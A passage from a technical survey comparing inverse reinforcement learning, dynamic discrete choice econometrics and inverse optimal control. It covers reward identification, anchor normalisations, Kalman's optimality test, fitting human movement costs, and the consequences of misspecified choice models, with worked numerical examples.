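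Rust's model contains something close to an anchor, even without assuming that running cost is linear in mileage. Replacing an engine costs the same at every mileage, and next month's mileage then doesn't depend on the old engine. Any non-constant shaping term would make the replacement cost vary with mileage. So if replacement costs the same for every engine, the running cost at each mileage could be estimated without assuming a functional form, up to the usual constant and units.

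Often nobody knows the reward of any action, so analysts set the reward to zero for the action that looks like doing nothing. Suppose the observer of the machine treats running it as doing nothing and sets that reward to zero in both states. The same equations then give a reward of −7.67 for repairing a good machine and +1.67 for repairing a worn one. These rewards reproduce the operator's behaviour exactly, so no test on the existing data can reject them. For various changes, the table shows the share of days with a worn machine on which each set of rewards predicts a repair.

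| Change | True rewards | Rewards from the wrong anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Subsidy of 1 for every repair | 82% | 82% |
| Reward for a repair halves | 86% | 57% |
| Half the repairs of a worn machine fail | 31% | 77% |

In the last row, the wrong rewards predict that the operator will repair more often when repairs become less reliable. The observer has mistaken the benefit of having a good machine for a liking for repair work, and an operator who liked repair work would get to do more of it when repairs fail.

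### Predictions that need no anchor

The subsidy prediction is correct in both columns. In 2021, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues examined which counterfactual predictions still hold when the reward is only partly identified. Rawat and Rust quote their conclusion that there is reason for caution, but that important classes of predictions don't depend on the identifying restriction.

In the machine example, a subsidy adds a known amount to the reward and doesn't change the transition probabilities, so the unknown shaping term still cancels along every trajectory. The term also cancels after an option is removed, provided that the remaining actions keep the same transition probabilities. Halving the reward is different because the size of the change depends on the unknown reward. If the transition probabilities change, the shaping term no longer cancels.

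This distinction also matters for interpreting field experiments. In 2006 Todd and Wolpin fitted a structural model of schooling and fertility to Mexican families who hadn't received a school subsidy, then used it to predict the subsidy's effects. Rawat and Rust cite this as a case where a model fitted to a control group accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group. The result is good evidence for the choice model, because the observed families had never faced the subsidy. But a subsidy is largely a known addition to the reward of one action, so the result doesn't tell us much about whether the model would predict behaviour correctly after, say, a change in how schooling affects later wages.

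### Different uses for the same formula

Economists attribute the randomness to hidden payoffs rather than to a preference for variety. The difference matters most for evaluating welfare, which is often why economists estimate preferences. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study of the Danish car market by Gillingham and co-authors. Denmark had long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax had varied too little for a purely statistical forecast of the effects of changing it. The estimated preferences implied that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon emissions.

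A robotics engineer usually wants a machine that drives or walks well, and can test that directly. If two rewards train equally good drivers, the engineer may not care which is correct. Nobody can test a claim about Danish welfare this way, so an economist has to defend the reward itself. This is one reason economists pay so much attention to anchors.

Structural estimation also pays more attention to standard errors than inverse reinforcement learning does. Rust's estimate of the replacement cost is 9.76 with a standard error of 1.23, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7.4 to 12.2. A reward learned by a neural network rarely comes with such an interval. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) notes that flexible inverse reinforcement learning typically lacks valid statistical inference,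 while classical econometric methods provide it only under a restrictive formula for the reward.

Economists also worry more about differences between the people or things they observe. Suppose half of all operators always repair a worn machine and the other half never do. A model with a single reward would describe every operator as nearly indifferent, so it would predict that a small subsidy changes many decisions when it might change none.

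Rust estimated separate costs for different groups of buses. Zurcher replaced the engines of the newer buses about 57,600 miles earlier than those of the 1975 model, although each replacement cost about 25 percent more. In the fitted model, this is because the newer buses' running costs rise faster. Every 5,000 miles adds about $3.90 to the monthly cost of a newer bus, compared with $1.70 for the older model. Most of the statistical difference between the groups comes from how far the buses travelled each month. A test based on the replacement decisions alone, using the likelihoods that Ferrall reports, rejects equal costs with a p-value of roughly 0.02.

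### Methods from both fields

Several recent methods combine econometric identification with algorithms from reinforcement learning. In 2025 Adusumilli and Eckardt published a version of Hotz and Miller's estimator that doesn't need transition probabilities. They approximate $M$ and $E$ by weighted sums of known functions, and choose the weights so that the equations above hold on average across consecutive records in the data. They use the observed next state and action in place of the average over all possible ones. A correction makes the reward estimate less sensitive to errors in the approximation, so the estimate's standard errors remain valid.

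This applies temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning tool, to an econometric equation. Rawat and Rust relay the expected result that nested fixed point and pseudo-likelihood estimates are more precise if the analyst knows the right formula for the transitions. As the transition model becomes richer, these estimates get worse and the new method overtakes them.

GLADIUS, by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, also appeared in 2025 and replaces the linear reward with neural networks. It maximises the likelihood of the observed choices while penalising violations of the soft Bellman equation. The penalty squares the error, and a squared error calculated from a single next state is too large on average, by $\gamma^2$ times the variance of the next state's value. GLADIUS separates out this excess. In the machine example, running a good machine leads to a value of 10.14 or 2.42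 with equal probability, so the squared error averages 3.72 even with the correct Q-values. An algorithm that minimised the squared error without removing the excess would therefore favour values that vary too little between states.

GLADIUS trains one network for the Q-values and another for the expected next value, which it uses to estimate and subtract the excess. It still requires an anchor action to turn Q-values into rewards. The error provably shrinks in proportion to the number of training steps and the amount of data, but the proof assumes that the networks can represent the true functions. EconIRL's *Choosing and Comparing Estimators*, the documentation of a software package that includes many of these methods, lists GLADIUS as a preview and treats the differences between actions as more trustworthy than the level of the reward.

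Neither method estimates the transition probabilities, but both still assume rational expectations, because they use the states that actually followed each choice in place of what the chooser expected. Rawat and Rust stress that a method without a model of the environment still makes an assumption about beliefs. An analyst who wants to predict behaviour in a changed environment also needs a model of that environment.

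Van der Laan and co-authors study what an observer can estimate without an anchor, and give confidence intervals for the estimates. They show that log π, used as if it were the reward, gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the original environment. For example, starting with a good machine, the schedule that always runs a good machine and always repairs a worn one has a total of −0.14 under log π, and the operator's own policy has a total of −0.28. The difference of 0.14 equals the difference between their true totals, 10 and 9.86.

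For analyses that do need the reward itself, van der Laan and colleagues generalise the anchor. They require only the average reward under some reference policy in each state, and knowing the reward of a single action is a special case. Their estimators allow flexible machine learning for both the choice probabilities and the transitions, and still provide the confidence intervals that economists expect. These intervals account only for sampling error, not for a wrong normalisation or a false choice model.

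Lee, Sudhir and Wang, whose work Rawat and Rust describe in their 2026 survey, apply adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to people reading serial fiction. The state includes the text of each chapter, and readers choose whether to continue. The original adversarial method separates reward from shaping only under conditions that fail here, because paying for a chapter makes the reward depend on the action. Lee, Sudhir and Wang instead assume that stopping gives zero reward and leads to a permanent state with zero value. They also allow for hidden groups of readers with different preferences.

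According to the fitted model, paywalls should go at the most engaging episodes, and weaker ones should be free so that readers continue through them. The anchor is plausible but could be wrong, because a reader who stops at a cliffhanger may be more frustrated than one who stops after a dull episode. The model's estimate of how much readers enjoy the next episode would then include some of that frustration. If the analyst knows how readers value money, predictions about a simple price change should still hold even if the anchor is wrong, but predictions about rewriting the story might not.

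## How do the assumptions compare with those of inverse optimal control?

Econometricians add hidden payoffs to their models because people's recorded choices vary. Control engineers often start from a demonstrator that doesn't vary, such as an autopilot that always applies the same correction to the same deviation. They look for a cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) that would make this response optimal. They treat any randomness in the record as error, and limit the ambiguity by considering only a narrow family of costs.

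Researchers disagree about what "inverse optimal control" covers. Arora and Doshi describe it as learning a mapping from states to actions, which need not involve recovering a reward. Their description doesn't fit the original problem, in which the mapping is given and the cost is unknown.

### Kalman's question

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Kalman asked which costs, if any, make a given control law optimal. He considered linear systems with a single control input, a fixed linear law and a quadratic cost, and assumed the controller can measure the whole state.

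Let $x$ be a deviation from some target that grows if nobody acts, and let $u$ be the correction:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x + u, \qquad u = -kx, \qquad \text{cost} = \int_0^\infty (q x^2 + \rho u^2)\,dt.$$

The number $k$ is the gain. Under this law the deviation changes at the rate $(1-k)x$, so it decays to zero if $k > 1$. The weights $q \ge 0$ and $\rho > 0$ penalise deviation and effort respectively.

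If the law is optimal, the smallest cost still to come from $x$ has the form $px^2$. At each moment, the controller balances the current cost against the change in the future cost:

$$\min_u\left\{qx^2 + \rho u^2 + 2px(x+u)\right\} = 0.$$

The best correction is $u = -(p/\rho)x$, so $k = p/\rho$. Substituting this into the equation gives

$$\frac{q}{\rho} = k(k-2).$$

A demonstrator with a gain of 3 therefore weights deviation three times as heavily as effort. Doubling both weights doesn't change the gain, so the observer learns only their ratio.

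With a gain of 1.5, the formula gives a ratio of −0.75. This law stabilises the system, but no non-negative $q$ makes it optimal, because a gain of 2 results in both less deviation and less effort. Starting from a deviation of 1, the weaker law lets the deviation last so long that the total effort, measured by the integral of $u^2$, is 2.25 instead of 2. The total squared deviation is 1 instead of 0.5.

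Kalman's general test uses the return difference. Cut the feedback loop, inject a signal, and subtract whatever comes back around the loop from what went in. Kalman proved that a stable law is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when the size of this difference, relative to the injected signal, is at least one at every frequency. In the example, its squared size at frequency ω is

$$\left|1 + \frac{k}{i\omega - 1}\right|^2 = \frac{\omega^2 + (k-1)^2}{\omega^2 + 1}.$$

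For a stabilising law, this is at least one at all frequencies if and only if $k \ge 2$, which agrees with the formula for $q/\rho$.

The condition connects optimality with an older reason for using feedback, to make a system less sensitive to variation in its parts. If the control acts 1 percent more strongly than expected, the controlled system's response to slow signals changes by about 0.5 percent when the gain is 3, but by about 2 percent when it is 1.5.

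### Why the assumption is testable

Under a steep regulariser with an unrestricted reward, any policy that gives every action positive probability is optimal for some reward. In Kalman's problem, many control laws are not optimal for any allowed cost. This difference comes from the narrow family of costs, not from randomness.

If the observer also allows an $xu$ term, the family includes the cost $(u + 1.5x)^2$. The law $u = -1.5x$ is optimal for this cost because it keeps the cost at zero. The same construction works for any linear law. It is the control counterpart of using log π as the reward, because the logarithm of a Gaussian policy centred on $-1.5x$ is a negative multiple of $(u+1.5x)^2$, plus a constant.

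Such a cost transfers just as badly. If the uncontrolled deviation grows twice as fast, so that $dx/dt = 2x + u$, an agent that minimises $(u+1.5x)^2$ still follows the old control law, $u = -1.5x$, and the deviation grows without limit. A cost from Kalman's narrower family transfers better. For the demonstrator with a gain of 3, the recovered ratio of 3 implies a new optimal gain of $2 + \sqrt{7}$, or about 4.65. Keeping the old gain would still stabilise the system, but the cost would be 29 percent higher than with the new gain.

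The test also depends on whether the demonstrator discounts future costs. With a discount rate δ, the formula becomes $q/\rho = k(k-2+\delta)$, and a gain of 1.5 is then optimal if δ = 0.6 and $q/\rho = 0.15$. So an observer who rejects optimality has rejected only the combination of a quadratic cost without a cross term, an infinite horizon and no discounting.

### Systems with several state variables

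With more state variables, the weights may not be identified even up to scale, as Palan, McCauley and colleagues point out in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020). Suppose an operator pushes a cart of mass 1, with position $y$ and velocity $v$, using the force $u = -y - 2v$. This law is optimal for the cost $y^2 + 2v^2 + u^2$, and it remains optimal if we add $m\,yv$ to the cost for any $m$ between about −2.83 and 2.83, the range in which the cost of a state can't be negative.

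The extra term is a case of potential shaping. Since $yv$ is the rate at which $y^2/2$ changes, its total depends only on where the cart starts, provided the cart comes to rest at the target. This ambiguity is harmless even if the cart's mass or friction changes, because speed is still the rate of change of position. An engineer can sometimes use physics to tell which shaping terms will remain harmless when the environment changes.

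For a system that moves in steps, $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$, with law $u = Kx$ and cost $x^\top Qx + u^\top Ru$, Kalman's question becomes a search for matrices $P$, $Q$ and $R$ that satisfy

$$Q + A^\top P(A+BK) - P = 0, \qquad RK + B^\top P(A+BK) = 0.$$

Here $x^\top Px$ is the remaining cost from state $x$. The left equation is the Bellman equation, and the right one means that no small change in the control lowers the total cost. The costs given by $P$ and $Q$ must be nonnegative for every state, and the cost given by $R$ must be positive for every nonzero control. When $K$ is known, both equations are linear in the unknowns, so a standard convex solver either finds a suitable cost or shows that none exists.

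Palan and colleagues use these equations to learn a control law from a few noisy demonstrations. They fit $K$ to the recorded controls and require it to be optimal for some quadratic cost, which guarantees that the law stabilises the system. In one test, they generated random systems with four state variables and two controls, and added large errors to the demonstrator's controls. Fitting without the constraint sometimes produced an unstable law, with infinite expected cost, but the constrained method never did. Because $K$ is unknown, the equations contain products of unknowns, so the algorithm may not find the best fit.

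They aim to find a good controller, and they warn that the recovered $Q$ and $R$ may not approach the true weights even when the recovered control law approaches the true one. They use optimality as prior knowledge about what sensible control looks like.

The linear-quadratic structure also greatly reduces computation. Rawat and Rust explain that dividing each of $d$ continuous state variables into $N$ steps creates $N^d$ states. In one example, Palan and colleagues use four state variables to describe a Boeing 747 in level flight. If each variable were divided into 90 steps, a table of values would need about 66 million entries, whereas the matrix $P$ contains ten distinct numbers.

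### Fitting human movement

Movement scientists ask the same question about the nervous system. *The Inactivation Principle*, a study of arm movements, traces the inverse approach back to Kalman. But an arm isn't a linear system, so researchers usually fit the cost numerically.

The bilevel method, which Mombaur and co-authors used to model walking, has the same two-loop structure as the nested fixed point method. The inner loop computes the optimal movement for a candidate set of weights. The outer loop adjusts the weights to minimise the distance between this movement and the recorded one, whereas the nested fixed point method maximises the likelihood of the observed choices. Minimising squared distance amounts to assuming that the person moves optimally and that the recording contains independent Gaussian errors with equal variance.

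Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, asked what cost people minimise when they reach for something. Many proposed costs predict almost the same path to a fixed point, so they chose a task in which the predictions differ. Twenty people closed their eyes and touched a tall vertical bar at any height they liked, in one quick movement. Each person did this 20 times from each of five starting postures.

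The candidate cost function was a weighted sum of eight terms from earlier theories, including the jerkiness of the hand's path, joint acceleration, torque and mechanical energy. Only the relative weights matter, so Berret and colleagues fixed the weight on joint acceleration at one. Fitting all the participants meant solving roughly 10,000 optimal control problems.

Participants mostly returned to the same part of the bar from a given posture, although nobody had told them to. A combination of mechanical work and squared joint acceleration reproduced their average movements better than any single cost function. This result also held under another distance measure that gave less weight to features that varied from trial to trial.

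Later evidence on composite costs is less clear. *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* reports another reaching experiment, in which the composite cost predicted paths with an average error of 5.5 cm, compared with 6.2 cm for a purely kinematic cost, but the difference was not significant. The energy cost alone had the largest error, at 15.5 cm. The tasks differed, but the result suggests that a second term may add little to a model that already favours smooth movement.

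Studies of walking show that the weights can be unstable. Maroger, Stasse and Watier (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control to Model Human Trajectories During Locomotion*, adapted Mombaur's model and fitted it to ten new people. Each person walked to a table from 40 combinations of starting position and direction. The comparison table lists their weights alongside Mombaur's, scaled so that the weight on duration is 1.

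| Cost term | Mombaur and co-authors | Maroger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1 | 1 |
| Forward acceleration | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Turning acceleration | 1.7 | almost 0 |
| Facing away from the goal | 5.2 | 1.3 |

The earlier fit penalises sideways acceleration less than forward acceleration, but the later one penalises it five times as heavily as forward acceleration. Maroger and colleagues also changed how the model treats the end of the walk, so we can't attribute the difference to the walkers alone. Still, the weights seem too sensitive to the model and the data to treat as facts about what people minimise when they walk.

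Both movement studies fitted average behaviour. This works when people make small errors around one best path, but it can fail when they choose between different paths. If half the walkers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average path goes through it. A softmax model would assign probability to paths on each side.

### Checking the optimality conditions directly

The inner loop is slow because it solves a new control problem for every candidate cost. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd proposed an alternative in 2011. An optimal decision satisfies certain equations, so the observer can put the recorded behaviour into those equations and choose the weights for which the equations come closest to holding.

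For the scalar system, write $u$ as $dx/dt - x$ and apply the calculus of variations. An optimal trajectory must satisfy

$$\frac{du}{dt} + u = \frac{q}{\rho}\,x$$

at every moment. A demonstrator with a gain of 3 has $dx/dt = -2x$, so $du/dt = 6x$ and the left-hand side is $6x - 3x = 3x$. The observer can read off the ratio of 3 without solving a control problem. With more terms in the cost, the equations remain linear in the weights, and finding the best weights is a least-squares problem.

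The disadvantage is that the conditions contain rates of change, which are sensitive to noise. Suppose a camera records position 100 times a second, as in Berret and colleagues' experiment, with independent errors of 1 mm. Accelerations calculated from three successive frames would then have errors of about 24 m/s², more than twice the acceleration due to gravity. Smoothing the record reduces these errors but can also remove part of the real movement.

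*Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet, 2024) combines the two approaches. A single-level method searches for the weights and an optimal trajectory together. It brings the trajectory as close as possible to the noisy record while requiring it to satisfy the optimality conditions exactly. Su and Judd's method in economics is based on the same idea. In Bečanović and colleagues' simulations, the single-level method was faster than the bilevel one and gave equivalent results.

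All these methods assume that the observer has listed the right cost terms. *Inverse Optimal Control for Deterministic Continuous time Nonlinear Systems* tests what happens when the true cost also contains an unknown term. Its method, which minimises violations of the optimality conditions, recovered the true cost better than earlier methods when the unknown term was small, and about as well when it was large. In these simulations, the method was therefore faster without being less robust to a wrong cost.

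### What one trajectory can reveal

The optimality equations also show when a single trajectory is enough to determine the cost weights. If there are $n$ weights, the observer needs $n-1$ independent equations to determine them up to scale. Every recorded moment supplies equations, but many may be redundant.

In the scalar example, one moment with a non-zero deviation determines $q/\rho$. If the observer adds a term $2\nu xu$ to the cost, the condition becomes

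$$\frac{du}{dt} + u = \frac{q - 2\nu}{\rho}\,x.$$

Under a linear law, both sides are always the same multiple of $x$, so a record of any length gives only one equation for two unknown ratios.

A person who walks straight towards a goal likewise provides no information about the cost of stepping sideways or turning. Maroger and colleagues started walkers at many angles so that those terms would affect their paths. In regularised problems, a second environment similarly provides information that the first lacks.

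Over a finite horizon, a demonstrator can be informative even if the environment does not change. If the scalar task ends at a known time and the final deviation is not penalised, the optimal gain falls to zero as the end approaches, and how it falls depends on $q/\rho$. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) studies such finite-horizon problems, including cases where the observed states and controls contain additive noise.

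### Demonstrations that are only locally good

Levine and Koltun's 2012 method connects the optimality conditions with maximum entropy. Suppose the dynamics are known and deterministic, so that the sequence of controls, $\mathbf u$, determines the trajectory. At λ = 1, the maximum entropy density is again proportional to $e^{r(\mathbf u)}$, where $r(\mathbf u)$ is the total reward. Normalising it requires an integral over all trajectories, which is usually intractable.

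Levine and Koltun approximate the reward around the demonstration by a quadratic function. If $g$ is the gradient of the reward there and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives, the integral becomes Gaussian and the log-likelihood is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,g^\top H^{-1}g + \tfrac12\log\det(-H) + \text{constant}.$$

The gradient term measures how badly the demonstration violates the optimality conditions. If the reward curves downwards in every direction, this term is never positive, and it is zero when no small change would improve the demonstration. The curvature term favours rewards under which nearby alternatives are clearly worse, and it prevents the algorithm from fitting the data by setting every weight to zero.

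If a single control has reward $-w(u-u^*)^2$ and the demonstrations scatter around $u^*$ with variance $s^2$, the average log-likelihood is $-ws^2 + \tfrac12\log(2w)$ plus a constant, which is largest at $w = 1/(2s^2)$. Demonstrations with a standard deviation of 0.5 give a weight of 2, and those with a standard deviation of 1 give 0.5. The scatter, which most control methods discard, determines the size of the reward relative to λ.

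Because the approximation is local, the demonstrator only has to do well compared with small variations on the same trajectory. For example, a driver who passes an obstacle on the left may not have noticed a slightly better gap on the right. A method that considers all trajectories might wrongly infer that the driver prefers the left. Levine and Koltun's method avoids this mistake, but it also learns nothing from the driver's choice of side. Guided Cost Learning instead uses samples to estimate the integral over all trajectories.

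### Paying to change the odds

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) found a class of control problems whose inverse is much easier to solve. In these problems, the passive dynamics $p(s'|s)$ describe how the state changes without control. The controller chooses the next-state probabilities $\pi(s'|s)$ directly and is penalised by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and $p$. The passive dynamics therefore act as the reference policy in a Kullback-Leibler regulariser.

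With λ = 1 and no discounting, in a task that ends when the system reaches a goal, the solution is

$$\pi(s'|s) = \frac{p(s'|s)\,e^{V(s')}}{\sum_{s''}p(s''|s)\,e^{V(s'')}}, \qquad V(s) = r(s) + \log\sum_{s'}p(s'|s)\,e^{V(s')}.$$

The equation for $V$ is linear in $e^{V}$, so such problems are called linearly solvable. The observer can estimate $V$ directly from recorded transitions by maximum likelihood, and every local optimum of the likelihood is global. The observer can then compute the reward from the equation on the right without searching for an optimal policy.

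Suppose a worn machine recovers by itself on 10 percent of days, an operator's efforts raise this to 70 percent, and the task ends when the machine is good. The odds of recovery increase by a factor of 21, so reaching the good state is worth log 21 (about 3.04) more than remaining worn. The reward for each worn day is then −log 3 (about −1.10).

The controller can only change the probabilities of transitions that already happen without control. The original worn machine never recovers by itself, so turning it into a good one would have an infinite cost, and the method doesn't apply.

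The penalty on control also depends on the noise. If random disturbances with variance $\sigma^2$ per unit of time act through the same channel as the control, the divergence equals $u^2/(2\sigma^2)$ per unit of time, so the same control must be penalised less in a noisier system. This link makes the calculation tractable, but there is no general reason for it to hold in practice. For example, a motor need not use less energy when the wind is gusty.

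### Where the variation comes from

The table sets out the usual assumptions of each approach. Levine and Koltun's method and linearly solvable control fall between the columns.

| | Inverse optimal control | Regularised inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | known, often linear | known, or available through samples |
| Policy | one best action in each state | a probability for each action |
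| Variation in the record | errors of measurement or execution | part of the demonstrator's choice |
| Cost or reward | a few weights on chosen terms | from a few weights to a neural network |
| Stability | required over an infinite horizon | not required when rewards are bounded and discounted |

The source of the variation in a demonstrator's actions determines what an observer can learn from it. If we add an entropy bonus to the scalar problem, the optimal policy becomes Gaussian, with mean $-kx$ and variance $\lambda/(2\rho)$. The observer can still infer $q/\rho$ from the mean, and can now infer $\rho$ relative to $\lambda$ from the variance. For a demonstrator with a gain of 3, a variance of 0.25 and $\lambda = 1$, the weights are $\rho = 2$ and $q = 6$. An engineer who attributes the same variance to a faulty actuator learns only that $q/\rho = 3$. This cost cannot explain a mean gain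 of 1.5, with or without the entropy bonus.

Measurement and execution errors also have different effects. If an actuator adds independent errors to the control, a regression of the recorded controls on the true deviations still gives a gain of 3 on average. If the actuator is perfect but the observer measures the deviations with an error variance equal to 20 percent of their true variance, the regression gives a gain of 2.5, which implies $q/\rho = 1.25$ instead of 3. If the error variance exceeds half the true variance, the estimated gain falls below 2, and an optimal demonstrator appears not to be optimal for any cost in the family. More data of the same quality would not correct this bias.

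### When the dynamics are unknown

Known dynamics are a common starting point in both inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning. Palan and colleagues distinguish the two fields partly by saying that inverse reinforcement learning does not assume known dynamics, which is true of methods that learn from samples but not of the basic maximum entropy algorithm.

For a demonstrator who never varies, the assumption is hard to drop. Suppose the observer knows only that $dx/dt = ax + bu$, and sees a perfect record in which $u = -3x$ and the deviation shrinks at rate 2. These facts imply $a - 3b = -2$, which doesn't determine $a$ and $b$ separately. The ratio of the weights is now

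$$\frac{q}{\rho} = k^2 - \frac{2ak}{b} = \frac{12}{b} - 9.$$

If $b$ is 1, the ratio is 3, as before. If $b$ is 0.8 it is 6, and if $b$ is 1.2 it is 1. All three explanations fit the record exactly, so small uncertainty about the strength of the control causes large uncertainty about the cost.

Execution errors can help here if the observer records the control actually applied, because they make $u$ vary independently of $x$. The observer can then separate the effect of the control from the system's own motion. A random policy provides the same information. If the demonstrator were perfectly consistent, the observer would have to disturb the system or measure the effect of the control separately.

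Control researchers are still working on these gaps. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (2024) considers a demonstrator who steers towards a target that the observer doesn't know. It also cites methods that replace a known model with recorded inputs and outputs, including versions of inverse Q-learning. Researchers are also still studying the ambiguity in the cost itself. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) addresses how to reconstruct the entire cost, starting from the matrix of control costs.

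## What goes wrong when the assumed choice model is false?

An observer who assumes the wrong regulariser can fit the demonstrator's choices perfectly and still mispredict the next one. The demonstrator in the earlier example chooses among four actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Suppose the next choice is between the second action for certain and a coin toss between the first and the third. Both options are worth −0.9 under the Tsallis rewards computed earlier, but under the Shannon rewards the certain action is better, at −1.61 against −1.75.

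New choices can show which prediction is right. If these two options are the only ones available, the Shannon model predicts that the demonstrator takes the certain action 54 percent of the time, and the Tsallis model predicts 50 percent. An observer would need about 1,500 choices to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Removing actions gives a better test. If only the first and second actions remain, the Shannon model predicts that the demonstrator takes the second one 67 percent of the time, because the odds between two actions don't depend on the others. The Tsallis model predicts 55 percent, and about 140 choices would be enough to tell the two models apart.

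Many observers can't change the options, though. They have to rely on an assumed model and hope that its errors don't matter much.

### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors an observer can afford. They write $f$ for the observer's model and $g$ for the process that really produces the behaviour. Both are functions that turn a reward into a policy. If the true reward is $r^*$, the observer sees the policy $g(r^*)$ and, with unlimited data, settles on some reward $\hat r$ for which

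$$f(\hat r) = g(r^*).$$

The model $f$ is robust to $g$ if every such $\hat r$ is equivalent to $r^*$. (Skalse and Abate also require that $g$ never produces a policy that $f$ rules out.)

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Two rewards meet the weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies in the observed environment, and the stricter one if they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that two rewards meet the stricter standard exactly when they differ by a positive scale factor, potential shaping, and shifts of reward between possible next states that leave the average unchanged. They also show that $f$ is robust to $g$ exactly when a demonstrator who follows $g$ acts like one who follows $f$ with the reward changed to an equivalent one.

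In a problem with one state, a policy is a lottery over actions, so the observer meets the stricter standard only if it ranks every lottery correctly. Suppose the four-action demonstrator follows the Tsallis rule and the observer assumes Shannon entropy. The observer correctly concludes that the fourth action is best, which is enough to meet the weaker standard here, but it ranks the coin toss incorrectly and so fails the stricter one.

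An observer who assumes exact optimality makes no allowance for errors and treats the demonstrator's actions as exactly the optimal ones. If the operator leaves a worn machine alone out of habit, the observer infers a reward that makes the habit optimal. Even when the assumption is true, the model does not meet the stricter standard, because an optimal policy shows only which actions are best.

Softmax over ordinary Q-values is much more robust. Under the weaker standard, it is robust to any process that gives every action positive probability and makes the optimal actions the most frequent in each state, because the observer correctly infers the best action from the frequencies, whatever the exact shape of the noise. Under the stricter standard, it is robust only to a wrong temperature.

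Rewards inferred with the wrong temperature can rank policies correctly in the original environment but mislead when the environment changes. Suppose the operator follows softmax over ordinary Q-values, and training has lowered the temperature λ to 0.46, so that the operator repairs a worn machine on nine days out of ten. An observer who still assumes λ = 1, and knows the rewards for running the machine, infers that a repair costs about 1 instead of 3. The inferred rewards equal 2.2 times the true ones plus a shaping term, so they rank every policy for this machine correctly. But if half of all repairs begin to fail, the observer will wrongly recommend repairing a worn machine, because a repair is then worthwhile at the inferred cost of 1 but not at the true cost of 3.

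Skalse and Abate place maximum causal entropy between these two models. It too is robust only to a wrong temperature under the stricter standard. Under the weaker one it is also robust to some other errors, but they found no intuitive description of these. The errors are hard to describe because a demonstrator who maximises causal entropy may take a suboptimal action most of the time if it leads to more options later.

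The earlier choice between left and right shows how this can mislead an observer. Left leads to one ending, and right leads to a choice between two equally good endings. Suppose each ending on the right is worth 0.3 more than the one on the left, with λ = 1 and no discounting. A demonstrator who merely makes mistakes goes right 57 percent of the time. A demonstrator who maximises causal entropy would go right 67 percent of the time even if all three endings were equal, so an observer who assumes this model concludes that the endings on the right are worse by 0.39. The opposite error is also possible. If the endings on the right are worse by 0.3, a demonstrator who maximises causal entropy still goes right 60 percent of the time, and an observer who assumes the demonstrator merely makes mistakes concludes that those endings are better.

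### Wrong discount factors and wrong transitions

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, even under the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate prove this for every model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, as long as actions affect the next state. To see why, suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is γ and the observer assumes $\hat\gamma$. The observer can't rule out a shaping term computed with $\hat\gamma$, which we can split into two parts:

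$$\hat\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (\hat\gamma - \gamma)\,\Phi(s').$$

The part in brackets has no effect on behaviour at the true discount factor. The rest is a bonus for reaching states with a high potential (or a penalty, if $\hat\gamma$ is too low). Since Φ can be as large as we like, it can outweigh the true reward and change the optimal policy.

Knowing some of the rewards removes the freedom to choose Φ, but assuming the wrong discount factor still distorts the rewards that have to be inferred. For example, the operator with entropy regularisation, λ = 1 and γ = ½, repairs a worn machine on 70 percent of days. The observer knows the rewards for running the machine and infers the reward for repairing a worn one, whose true value is −3.

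| Assumed discount factor | Inferred reward for repairing a worn machine |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | −2.04 |
| 0.5 | −3.00 |
| 0.6 | −4.10 |
| 0.9 | −8.61 |

An observer who thinks the operator ignores the future must conclude that the operator enjoys repairs. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers such a high repair cost that, at the operator's real discount factor, leaving a worn machine alone would be the best policy. Moderate errors do less harm, since repairing a worn machine remains optimal under the inferred rewards for any assumed discount factor up to about 0.65.

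This fits Skalse and Abate's caveat that their theorem is about whether the optimal policies are exactly the same. They expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct results. They still find the theorem surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and can seldom find out which one the demonstrator used. More varied demonstrators could help. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and co-authors that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both the reward and the discount factors.

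Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar problem. An observer might assume that a running machine stays good half the time. A reward of 7 for every run then has the same average as a reward of 14 for each run that leaves the machine good and 0 for each run that wears it out, so the observer's model predicts the same behaviour for both. If the machine actually stays good on only one run in ten, the second reward averages 1.4, and the two rewards can favour different policies. The observer can't tell from choices alone which reward to use.

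Skalse and Abate add that their negative results may not hold when the observer knows that the reward belongs to a small class. For example, if only one transition earns reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so assuming the wrong one does no harm.

### When small errors in behaviour matter

Equivalence is all or nothing, so it doesn't show whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore extend the analysis to distances between rewards in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that no model of human behaviour will ever be exact, so if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward, misspecification may be impossible to overcome in practice.

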